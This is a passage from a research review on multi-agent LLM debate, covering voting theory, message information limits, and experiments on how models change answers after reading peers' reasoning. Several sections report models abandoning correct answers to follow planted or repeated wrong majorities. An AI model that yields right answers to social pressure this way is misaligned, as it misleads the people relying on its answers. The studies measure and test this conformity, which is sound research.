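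A vote can raise accuracy even if no agent improves. If five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time. For questions with more options, Choi and colleagues prove that a vote over enough independent answers is almost certain to be right if each agent is more likely to choose the right option than any other, even if that probability is below one half. Their bound applies to more than *K*/Δ² answers, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the right option's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 answers, so the bound doesn't apply to a group of five.

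Real models' errors are strongly correlated, as He (2026) notes in *Minority Sentinel*. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, uses a standard formula for the consequences. If *K* answers have the same accuracy *p* and every two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the share of right answers is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*K* × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ].

This equals the variance for *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, five answers are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and no number of answers is equivalent to more than two. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.49 among 16 answers from one small model, equivalent to about 1.9 independent answers. The conversion is exact for averages but approximate for votes.

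Part of this correlation arises because questions differ in difficulty, and copies of a model tend to fail together on the hard ones. Suppose a model picks a particular wrong option 45% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. Drawing more answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong, a weakness that Yin and colleagues hoped to overcome with exchange. In He's debates among three different models, the minority was right in roughly one in four cases where the models disagreed. To benefit, a reader would have to recognise those cases, because always adopting the minority answer would lower accuracy.

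Correlated errors also leave less for an exchange to correct. If two models both have accuracy *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, each mixed state (one model right, the other wrong) occurs on a share *w* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ) of questions. At an accuracy of 70%, *w* is 21% when errors are independent and 10.5% when ρ = 0.5. If the models are always right or wrong together, *w* is zero, and any gain has to come from questions that both models initially got wrong.

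Exchange can itself increase the correlation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses agents that, in each round, copy a randomly chosen peer with some fixed probability. Average accuracy stays the same, as in the urn model, but eventually all agents agree. In the yes-or-no example, their unanimous answer is right 60% of the time, while a vote over their first answers would have been right 68% of the time. To match that vote, a debate that ends in unanimity would have to raise each agent's accuracy by eight points.

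### What a message can add

Information theory gives another reason to doubt that exchange helps. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a single agent that has the full context *C*, meaning the question and all the reasoning so far. They compare it with a system whose agents see only messages *M* produced from *C*. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of the field, then gives

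*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *Y* is the right answer and *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The reason is simple. Anyone who has *C* can produce *M* from it and then do whatever a reader of *M* would do. The lowest achievable error rate with *C* is therefore never higher than with *M*.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version for agents that share a question and may also hold private evidence. Each message depends on the question, the sender's private evidence, earlier messages and random draws unrelated to the answer. If the private evidence adds nothing to what the question already reveals about the answer, neither does the transcript, regardless of the number of rounds. This seems to cover multiple-choice tests, in which every agent gets the same question and options.

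When agents hold different facts, exchanging those facts can raise accuracy more than exchanging probabilities. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the shop delivered. The agents can determine whether the order is correct by sharing these facts, but not by sharing probabilities, because with two equally likely types each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match. In a larger version of the task, a model that received the facts judged all 60 cases correctly, while combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct judgements.

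It is harder to decide whether different models hold private evidence in this sense, because much of what a model can recall is in its weights, the numbers set during training. Suppose a question asks which enzyme a certain drug blocks, and only one of two models learned this in training. Both models receive the same prompt, but a message from that model stating the fact gives the other information it lacks.

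The theorem holds in this example only because it assumes an ideal reader. That reader knows how questions and answers go together in general, so it already knows which enzyme the drug blocks and could learn nothing from any model's weights. For a real receiver, it makes more sense to treat the sender's weights as private evidence. The theorem's condition then fails, because those weights can contain information about the answer that is in neither the question nor the receiver's weights. Tran and Kiela's argument has the same gap, since a single agent cannot produce the message of a model whose knowledge it doesn't have.

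The argument is much stronger for copies of one model, which have the same weights. Even so, copies can help each other, because their computation is limited. The question about the striking clock contains enough information to work out the answer, 11 seconds, but a model can still answer 10. Similarly, a message that the factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97 adds no information in the technical sense, because the number determines its own factors. But it lets the reader check the factors with one multiplication instead of finding them through many trial divisions. A message can save its reader work in this way whenever a solution is easier to check than to find.

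Chu and Shen show that a model can have information and still fail to use it. They gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and asked it for one of them. It got 22 of 25 cases right when allowed 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 when allowed 32,768.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore notes that the theorem doesn't rank debate against voting when both use the same amount of computation. A model can use computation to read a peer's response, draw more answers or reason for longer. Tran and Kiela allow for another exception, in which several agents working from well-chosen messages may match or outperform a single agent that makes poor use of a long or cluttered context. This matters less for exam questions, which are usually short, and an exchange makes the context longer.

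### A threshold for accuracy

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also derives a formula for the starting accuracy at which exchange turns from helpful to harmful. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If accuracy before the round is *p*, then (1 − *p*)*a* of all agents become right and *pb* become wrong, so the change in accuracy is

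(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb* = *a* − (*a* + *b*)*p*.

This is zero at

*p*\* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Accuracy rises if it starts below *p*\* and falls if it starts above. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10, the threshold is 0.6. An accuracy of 0.3 rises by 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.075, or 7.5 points. An accuracy of 0.8 changes by 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.05, or −5 points. It falls even though each wrong agent is more likely to switch than each right one, because there are so many more right agents that more of them switch.

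Each round also multiplies the distance between accuracy and the threshold by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75. Accuracy that starts at 0.3 rises to 0.375 and then to about 0.43, while accuracy that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.75 and then to about 0.71. With enough rounds, strong and weak groups both end up near 0.6.

All of this assumes that *a* and *b* are constant and, in particular, don't depend on how many peers are right. That is doubtful, because a wrong agent that reads four sound solutions should be more likely to switch than one that reads four copies of its own mistake. In terms of the accuracy identity, *a* is the average of the correction rate and both-wrong recovery, weighted by how often the sender is right, so it should change with the group's accuracy.

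Yang and Zhao's results don't fit constant rates either. If the rates were constant, the net share of errors that a round removes would be *a* − *bp*/(1 − *p*), which grows as questions get harder and *p* falls. In their study, this share shrank as questions got harder.

A threshold can appear even without communication. Suppose agents ignore each other and answer afresh in every round, with an accuracy of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. Average accuracy stays at 0.6, but 37.5% of wrong answers become right and 25% of right answers become wrong. For these rates, the formula gives a threshold of 0.6. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that such fresh draws always give a threshold equal to average accuracy. He also shows that a threshold calculated from a transcript is higher than the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy rose in that transcript, so such a threshold is not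 independent evidence for the theory.

He therefore also considers two alternatives to constant rates, and counts only switches beyond those that would happen without communication. The table applies all three to the example, where *x* is the share of peers that are right, assumed to equal the group's accuracy.

| Influence of peers | Chance that a wrong agent becomes right | Chance that a right agent becomes wrong | Change from 30% accuracy | Change from 80% accuracy |
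|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | *a* | *b* | +7.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Proportional to opposing peers | *ax* | *b*(1 − *x*) | +1.1 points | +0.8 points |
| Stronger for large majorities | *ax*² | *b*(1 − *x*)² | −0.5 points | +1.6 points |

Accuracy does not change when influence is proportional and *a* = *b*, as in the martingale result. When large majorities have more than proportional influence, the pattern under constant rates reverses. Groups that start with accuracy above *b*/(*a* + *b*), here 0.4, improve, and groups that start below it get worse. Exchange would then raise accuracy on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, where constant rates predict the largest gains.

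## Experiments on receiving another model's reasoning

Li and colleagues measured how often a message changed a receiver's wrong answer to a right one, and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one. They used three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model with four billion weights. Three of their four tests were multiple choice: MedQA (medical exam questions), ARC-Challenge (school science) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The fourth, GSM8K, has school maths word problems with numerical answers.

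### What the receivers did with a message

After freezing the first answers, Li and colleagues kept the 430 questions that at least one copy had answered wrong. Each question has six sender-receiver directions, which makes 2,580 cases. In 840 of these, exactly one of the two models was right at first, and the correction and preservation rates are based on those 840 cases.

The receiver got no message, the sender's answer alone, or the sender's full solution, which averaged 518 tokens on MedQA. The receiver was prompted to change its answer only if it found a concrete error in its own reasoning or better-supported evidence. Li and colleagues repeated the test on MedQA and GPQA-Diamond with the larger Qwen3-8B.

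| Test and model | No message: correction | No message: preservation | Answer only: correction | Answer only: preservation | Full reasoning: correction | Full reasoning: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 4B | 7% | 98% | 39% | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 8% | 93% | 39% | 63% | 81% | 35% |
| GSM8K, 4B | 13% | 92% | 39% | 71% | 51% | 52% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4B | 14% | 96% | 56% | 63% | 75% | 47% |
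| MedQA, 8B | 8% | 93% | 32% | 86% | 77% | 47% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 15% | 93% | 51% | 66% | 70% | 44% |

Reading a full solution has a large effect. On MedQA, receivers that had answered incorrectly corrected 7% of their errors when they only reconsidered, and 80% when they read the reasoning of a sender that had answered correctly. But receivers that had answered correctly gave up their answer more often than not after reading an incorrect sender's reasoning, despite the instruction. These rates are rough because they come from only 58 questions. The 95% intervals are 72% to 88% for correcting an incorrect answer and 32% to 53% for keeping a correct one.

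Full reasoning is clearly more persuasive than a bare answer, but it is much less clear whether it also helps the receiver tell right from wrong. The mixed cases produce a net gain only if the correction and preservation rates add up to more than 100%. With Qwen3-4B, the sum was 119% for answers alone and 122% for full reasoning on MedQA, 102% and 115% on ARC-Challenge, 110% and 103% on GSM8K, and 119% and 122% on GPQA-Diamond. All four differences are within the margin of error.

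Li and colleagues also compared sending the bare answer with a policy that ignores content. Under this policy, the software would deliver full reasoning in a random 32% of the MedQA cases and nothing in the rest. Receivers would keep as many right answers as they do with bare answers, but would correct 31% of their errors instead of 39%. That difference, too, is within the margin of error, as are the corresponding differences on the other three tests.

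A programming test went better. Full solutions raised the number of corrected programs from 16 to 21 out of 28, and the number of correct programs preserved stayed at 26 out of 28. Defects may be easier to spot in a program than in a medical argument, but the sample is tiny, and in about a third of these cases the first attempt had run out of tokens.

### Why overall accuracy hardly changed

On MedQA, estimated accuracy over all 300 questions was 69.3% for the first answers, 70.3% after a second attempt without a message and 70.9% after reading full reasoning. The last difference is small because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Compared with no message, receivers who read full reasoning corrected 85 more wrong answers when the sender was right. They also abandoned 65 more right answers when the sender was wrong and corrected 9 fewer answers when both models were wrong, for a net gain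 of 11 right answers in 720 cases.

The effects of messages are even harder to see in accuracy on GSM8K. Li and colleagues tested two channels besides text on this benchmark, StateBridge and LatentMAS, which pass the sender's internal numerical states. Estimated accuracy stayed between 94.68% and 94.79% with each of the three channels and with no message, although preservation ranged from 47% to 74% across the channels. All three copies were initially right on 1,225 of the 1,319 questions, which left little room for any message to matter.

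The largest gain from full reasoning over a second attempt without a message was on GPQA-Diamond, where accuracy rose from 54.6% to 56.3%. More than a quarter of this gain is extrapolated, because Li and colleagues ran only 124 of the 480 cases from questions that all three copies had got right. In those 124 cases, receivers lost three right answers without a message and one with full reasoning, and the estimate scales that difference of two up to all 480.

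### A stricter checking instruction

Because receivers might accept too much of what they read, Li and colleagues tested whether a more careful prompt would help on MedQA and GPQA-Diamond. The receiver first checks each claim in the message against the question, without comparing the claim to its own answer. It then checks its own reasoning in the same way and gives the answer supported by the claims that pass these checks.

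With full reasoning on MedQA, the stricter prompt raised preservation from 42% to 67% and lowered correction from 80% to 57%. On GPQA-Diamond, preservation rose from 47% to 61% and correction fell from 75% to 55%. The sum of the two rates went from 122% to 124% on MedQA and from 122% to 117% on GPQA-Diamond, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The stricter prompt made receivers less likely to change their answers, but there is no sign that it made them better at judging text.

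On MedQA, the same prompt had opposite effects on the other two channels, raising the sum from 103% to 122% for LatentMAS and lowering it from 126% to 113% for StateBridge. Prompt wording can evidently matter more than model size. Changing the prompt moved preservation on MedQA by 25 points, while the larger and smaller models' rates under the original prompt were within five points of each other.

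### When both models start out wrong

Yang and Zhao's scores on their hardest questions are possible only if models recover the correct answer at least about 34% of the time when both were initially wrong. Li and colleagues measured this rate for Qwen3-4B and found it was far lower.

| Message | MedQA | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
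| Full reasoning | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| StateBridge | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| LatentMAS | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Across the four tests, receivers recovered in 32 of 1,530 cases without a message and in 11 after reading full reasoning. A wrong peer's argument therefore seems to make recovery less likely than a second attempt alone. Yang and Zhao's results require a recovery rate 13 times the highest in the table for any message, and about 24 times the highest for text.

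The answers are also evidence against elimination as an explanation. A receiver that rejected both arguments would move to an option that neither model had chosen. On the three multiple-choice tests, receivers given the full reasoning did this in at most 30 of 2,016 cases. When both models were wrong, receivers switched from their own wrong answer to the sender's different wrong answer 135 times and to the right answer 9 times. The models disagreed often, and receivers mostly resolved the disagreements by adopting the sender's answer.

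The two studies differ in ways that could raise the rate in Yang and Zhao's. Yang and Zhao paired different models, several of them much larger than Qwen3-4B, whereas Li and colleagues used three copies of one model. Partners in Yang and Zhao's pairs may therefore have learned different things. Their questions are about sociology, where misconceptions may be easier to correct than errors in medicine or physics. Li and colleagues' prompt discourages a receiver from changing its answer without a concrete reason, which may reduce lucky guesses.

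Each of these differences could plausibly raise a rate of 1% or 2%, but it is hard to believe that together they raise it to 34%, particularly since the Qwen models in Yang and Zhao's study would need rates of 45% and 49%. Li and colleagues did not measure both-wrong recovery with Qwen3-8B, so there is no direct evidence on how the recovery rate changes with model size.

### Reasoning passed between models of different sizes

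Li and colleagues' senders and receivers were equally able, but a mentor is normally stronger than the model it helps. Khalafyan (2025), in *Better Thinking or a Bigger Model?*, tested mentors that were weaker than, as strong as, and stronger than the receiver. Five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, wrote out their reasoning on 448 multiple-choice questions from GPQA's main set. Each model then received every model's reasoning, including its own, and answered with a single letter. The table shows the share of correct answers.

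| Source of the reasoning | 0.6B answers | 1.7B answers | 4B answers | 8B answers | 14B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14.1% | 16.5% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.5% |
| 1.7B | 22.1% | 27.2% | 29.5% | 32.4% | 33.7% |
| 4B | 34.2% | 34.6% | 40.9% | 41.1% | 42.0% |
| 8B | 42.2% | 43.1% | 44.0% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 14B | 54.2% | 54.7% | 55.6% | 58.7% | 59.2% |

Every model did better with a larger model's reasoning than with its own, and worse with a smaller model's. The 0.6B model's accuracy rose from 14% with its own reasoning to 54% with the 14B model's. The 14B model's accuracy fell from 59% to 21%, below chance, when it received the 0.6B model's reasoning. Switching from the smallest to the largest model as the source of reasoning added 36 to 40 percentage points, while the same switch in the answering model added only 5 to 12.

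No pair of models was more accurate than the larger model in the pair using its own reasoning. Passing the 14B model's reasoning to a smaller model would therefore not improve accuracy over letting the 14B model answer, though a smaller model may be cheaper to run for the final step.

This experiment probably exaggerates the harm from weak reasoning. The answering model could not reason for itself and had no earlier answer to fall back on, so it could do little except take the conclusion from the reasoning it received. The 0.6B model's reasoning also averaged 14,566 tokens, about three times the length of the 14B model's, and the software truncated inputs longer than 32,768 tokens. Some of those texts may never have reached a conclusion.

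Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, found equally strong transfer across model families. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU, their four weaker models scored 41% to 63% alone, and the three stronger ones scored 76% to 83%. After reading a stronger model's complete reasoning, the weaker models scored on average within half a percentage point of that model.

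That could mean that the readers only copied the answer at the end. To test this, Cheng and colleagues cut the reasoning into ten segments, revealed them one by one, and made the reader answer immediately after each. On MMLU-Pro, 64% of the readers' first right answers came before the text had stated the answer. Some of these reflect the readers' own knowledge, because the readers differed in accuracy even before they saw any reasoning. On AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers instead of options, 94.5% of first right answers came only once the text had stated the answer.

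A stated answer can strongly influence a model even when it contradicts the reasoning before it. *The Last Word Often Wins*, a 2026 study of corrupted reasoning, combined sound or faulty reasoning with a right or wrong final line. An eight-billion-parameter model was right 99% of the time when faulty reasoning ended in the right answer, and 35% of the time when sound reasoning ended in a wrong one. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning persuades models far more than an answer alone. Both findings can be true if the final line determines which answer a model adopts, and the reasoning determines whether a model that already has an answer gives it up.

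Model family matters as well as ability. *CoT-X* (2025), a study of eight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, found that reasoning transferred best within a family. Between families, Qwen3 models made better use of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning than DeepSeek-R1 models made of Qwen3 reasoning.

### Partial and interactive mentoring

A mentor can also give part of a solution, step in now and then, or answer questions. Most tests of such help use mathematics or programming problems without answer options, so the model being helped cannot guess among options or eliminate them.

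The main exception is *MentorCollab* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a small model writes the solution and a large one occasionally intervenes. At a random quarter of positions, the software compares the next word that each model would write. If the words differ, both models draft 16 tokens, and either the small model or a separately trained classifier picks one of the drafts.

Wang and colleagues tested five small models on three tests, with and without reasoning from mentor models. Averaged over mentors, accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, and the mean gain was three points. All five models improved on MATH, a set of competition problems that is not multiple choice. On the two multiple-choice tests, four models improved on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level knowledge, and three improved on a set of crime puzzles with listed suspects. The clearest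 harm was on the puzzles, where Llama-3.2-3B scored 53% alone and between 38% and 50% with a mentor.

The main tests put the mentors at a severe disadvantage because all answers had to fit into 512 tokens. Under this limit, Qwen3-14B alone scored 1.8% on MATH, mostly because it ran out of tokens. With 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4% alone, its mentor Qwen3-32B scored 49.4%, and the two together scored 51.4%, a small lead over the mentor. In Khalafyan's experiment, no pair had any lead over the mentor. Checking the drafts seems to matter for the better small models, since Qwen3-8B lost accuracy when the software frequently inserted the mentor's text without checking it.

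In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model start a solution to a MATH problem and another finish it. They cut the first model's text where its cumulative log-probability reached 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, a measure that gives more weight to text the model was less certain about.

| Started by | Finished by | Finisher alone | Early cut | Midway cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
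| Gemma-3-4B (68.1% alone) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1% alone) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8% alone) | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.8% alone) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Longer openings from another model's reasoning helped more. A short opening could be worse than none, as Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell four to six points when it took over early from a stronger model. Lu and colleagues conclude that handovers work better within a model family. Their figures only partly support this, because Llama-3.1-8B did much better with openings from Gemma than with those from the larger Llama model.

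Partial guidance helps a model little on problems far beyond its ability. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten models the opening of a stronger model's correct reasoning on mathematics problems that the models had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were this hard for all ten, no model scored above 9.2%. In programming, the best score was 47.3%, but most of that guidance already contained the answer.

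Li and Goyal also tested how much irrelevant reasoning harms accuracy. They took mathematics problems that all 15 of their models always solved and inserted reasoning about a different problem into each model's own working. The models still solved 75% of the problems on average. Scores ranged from 29% for LIMO-32B to 98% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Models that scored well on ordinary tests could still do badly on this one.

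In *Socratic Students* (2025), Ambati, Niu and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter student models question a 72-billion-parameter teacher over six turns. The teacher was told not to reveal the answer. The tasks were programming and GSM8K problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually could not. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, rose on GSM8K by 0.85 for one student and 0.78 for the other, and on programming by 0.47 and 0.65 respectively. Training the students on questions that had proved useful let them reach the same level three turns sooner.

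Gains of this size are weaker evidence for dialogue than they appear, because on GSM8K a student gained about as much from a copy of itself as from a stronger teacher. The students had to give their final answers without any working, so the conversation was their only chance to reason in writing, which may account for most of the gain. In programming, the choice of teacher did matter. Teachers with 32 and 72 billion weights added about 0.3 and 0.4, while smaller ones did not help and could do harm.

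### Is passive reading as weak as it looked?

Yang and Zhao found that one-way consultation was barely better than solo answering. Models could make full use of what they read and still produce this average, because learners met weaker mentors as well as stronger ones, and the help and harm could cancel out. They did cancel out in Khalafyan's experiment, where models scored 37.6% on average with their own reasoning and 37.5% with another model's.

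Applying Li and colleagues' MedQA rates for full reasoning to Yang and Zhao's solo scores gives a rough predicted mean accuracy of 9% on high-difficulty questions, 41% on medium and 68% on low. This prediction treats the errors of different models as independent within each difficulty level. Yang and Zhao report 8%, 36% and 67% for one-way consultation, close to what ordinary reading of another model's reasoning would produce. Their two-way scores are much higher than this would predict.

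On low-difficulty questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved little with mentors that were usually right. Qwen-Plus stayed at 86% with worse mentors, although by the same calculation it would have fallen to about 72%. The mentors, good or bad, apparently had little effect on Yang and Zhao's learners.

Passive reading can therefore improve accuracy much more than the three-way study suggests. A weak model that reads a strong model's complete reasoning can come close to the strong model's accuracy. When the models are equally able, the gains and losses from reading largely offset each other, and Li and colleagues' receivers scored at most about two points higher than a second attempt.

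## Experiments that separate peer influence from a second attempt

A model that changes its answer after reading a peer's argument might have changed it on a second attempt anyway, especially if the prompt implies that the first answer was wrong. Hao and colleagues measured the effect of wording on GPQA-Diamond by showing GPT-4o only its own earlier answer. The model changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

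Counting changed answers therefore overstates what peers contribute. Li and colleagues corrected for this in single receivers with their no-message condition. Other teams have applied the same control to whole groups, which usually answer by vote.

### One first answer, three second rounds

In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The copies disagreed on 1,048, and second-round records exist for 1,040 of those, or 5,200 first answers. Each copy reconsidered its answer in three separate runs, each with a different prompt. One prompt contained only the copy's own earlier answer, another added the other four copies' answers, and the third also added their reasoning. All three prompts ended with the same request to reconsider.

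| What each copy saw in the second round | Answers changed (disputed questions) | Individual accuracy (disputed questions) | Accuracy of the group vote (all questions) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Own answer only (second attempt) | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Own answer and peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Own answer, peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

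Of the 2,436 answers that changed when the copies saw their peers' answers, 1,342 also changed in the run without peers, though not always to the same option.

The second attempt also accounts for most of the improvement. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions rose by 9.0 points between the first answers and the full exchange. The second attempt alone produced 5.3 of those points, the peers' answers added 2.3 and their reasoning added 1.4.

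Even the 5.3 points may have little to do with careful reconsideration, because selecting questions on which the copies disagree can make the first answers look unusually bad. Suppose each copy gets a question right 90% of the time. Five copies will disagree on it about 41% of the time, and in those cases only 76% of their answers will be right on average. Fresh answers would again be right 90% of the time. On questions that the copies usually get wrong, fresh answers would be less accurate than the disputed first ones, but GPT-4o gets three-quarters of the whole test right, so the upward shift could well be larger overall. The comparison between the three second rounds is still fair, since all of them start from the same answers.

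To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same in the run without peers. After seeing their peers' answers, the copies switched to one of those answers in 960 of these cases, or 29%. The switches corrected 349 wrong answers, changed 295 right answers to wrong ones, and in 316 cases replaced one wrong answer with a different wrong answer. In another 487 cases, the copies adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the peers' reasoning. Those switches corrected 146 answers and introduced 166 new errors.

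Hao and colleagues call the 960 switches strict conformity. The name is a little too strong, because an answer that stays the same on one second attempt might change on another. Some of the 960 switches may have occurred by chance and landed on an option that a peer had also chosen. Repeating the run without peers would show how many switches were due to chance.

The copies had some ability to tell good answers from bad. Hao and colleagues compared right and wrong copies that had equal support among their peers, counting wrong copies only if at least one peer was right. Wrong copies switched to the right answer in 33% of cases, and right copies switched to a peer's wrong answer in 24%. Adding reasoning raised these rates to 40% and 32% but left the difference at about eight points, much as Li and colleagues found with smaller models. The copies had limited opportunity to use this ability.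 Of those that stuck to a wrong answer in the run without peers, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

A peer's message can also do more harm than good, even after accounting for the effect of a second attempt. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. The model reviewed its answer twice under identical instructions, once with a peer's message and once with a neutral placeholder. It scored four points lower with the message.

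### How individuals can improve while the vote does not

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, models gave about 190 more correct individual answers after reading their peers' reasoning than after a second attempt alone. The group vote was correct on 77.35% of questions in both cases, because the exchange corrected 107 votes that were wrong after the second attempt and made 107 correct ones wrong.

An extra right answer helps a vote only if it changes the winning option. Suppose five copies of a model answer two questions. At first, three are right on the first question, while on the second, two are right and three share the same wrong answer. After the exchange, all five are right on the first question and only one is right on the second. The number of right answers has risen from five to six, but the vote still gets one question right and one wrong.

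This happens when members of the minority join the majority. Some switch to a correct answer, others abandon one, and the vote stays the same. The vote improves only if enough members leave a wrong majority, but many of the copies in a wrong majority see mostly their own mistake repeated in their peers' responses.

The exchange used 57% more tokens than the second attempt. That figure includes the first round, which was the same for both, and averages over the many questions that had no second round. The second round alone used about 3.6 times as many tokens with the peers' reasoning as without any peers. The 95% interval for the difference in vote accuracy runs from −0.6 to +0.6 points, so any benefit from the exchange is probably small, at least for five copies of GPT-4o and a single round of exchange.

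### Following the majority

Copies of a model rarely produce every mix of right and wrong answers on the same question, so Hao and colleagues also set the peers' answers themselves. They chose 250 questions, and for each one they used a copy of GPT-4o that had answered wrongly and kept its wrong answer in a second attempt. They then showed each copy four peers' answers, without reasoning, in four versions of the same prompt.

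| Planted peers with the right answer | Receiver's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None of four | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

One right peer, against three who agreed on a wrong answer, raised accuracy by only 8 points, while a second right peer added 47. If the receivers had been able to recognise the right answer when they saw it, one right peer would have corrected many of them. The number of peers who gave an answer evidently mattered much more than whether it was right.

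This test covers questions on which the model was firmly wrong, so it may have had little besides its peers' answers to rely on. In another test, Hao and colleagues took 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o had answered correctly, and planted three peers who agreed on a wrong answer and one who was right. GPT-4o gave up its answer only 5% of the time. Most of these questions were probably easy for it, so a majority seems to sway the model mainly when it is unsure.

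*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered alone, then answered with answers from invented peers in its prompt. On MMLU, a single wrong peer made the models abandon 11% of their right answers, and four unanimous wrong peers made them abandon 23%. On the harder GPQA, the figures were 37% and 55%. A second attempt alone could have changed some of these answers, but it would not have moved them to one particular option. On MMLU, 84% of the abandoned answers moved to the option the peers had named, while random switching among the three wrong options would have moved only about a third there.

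Lucky guesses inflate these rates, because a model has little basis for keeping them. Four wrong peers reversed 15% of the MMLU answers that had withstood one wrong peer and 73% of the rest. Model size did not predict how easily a model's answers were reversed, but across the 57 MMLU subjects, reversals were far more common where the models' average accuracy was lower.

Much of this apparent peer pressure occurs without a peer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights the same question twice and inserted different lines of text before the second answer. The table shows how many right answers the models lost.

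| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines naming a wrong option, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same wrong option from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same wrong option from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

An assertion with no stated source caused most of the loss of right answers, and attributing it to ordinary people slightly reduced the loss. When the repeated option was right, the unattributed version corrected 63% of wrong answers. The models therefore adopted a repeated answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so by the accuracy identity they had nothing to gain from questions where only one side is right. The models were small, though, and had to answer immediately without reasoning. In the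 main test, Hu and Qu also pushed the wrong option that the model considered most likely, but the models still lost 61% of their right answers when the wrong option was chosen at random.

Telling models to resist peer influence does not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o not to change its answer merely because others disagreed, in the 20% of cases where a switch seemed most likely. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off with five instructions that demanded an immediate answer. Instructions that helped models keep right answers also made them reject more corrections.

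Having models reason before answering was the only method that helped them both keep right answers and accept corrections, and it did so only in MMLU subjects where models can usually derive the answer themselves. In those subjects, models kept 7 points more of their right answers and accepted 10 points more of the corrections. On GPQA, reasoning first had the same trade-off between the two as the other methods. Some of the improvement would probably appear without peers, because the models had given their first answers without reasoning.

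### The same controls on newer models

Hao and colleagues repeated their main experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, both newer than GPT-4o. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and five copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337. When identical models agree this often, an exchange of reasoning has much less to change.

On a second attempt at disputed questions without peers' answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it was shown its peers' answers, but a study without the no-peer control would have attributed those changes to the peers. Among answers that were stable without peers, showing the peers' answers led to almost as many new errors as corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 40 corrections and 39 new errors, and Qwen3-Plus made 39 corrections and 37 new errors.

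Hao and colleagues also used all three models to test what makes a wrong answer persuasive. They told the receiver that its earlier answer was the right option, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The generic text in the table described the peer's answer as suitable and consistent but did not discuss the question.

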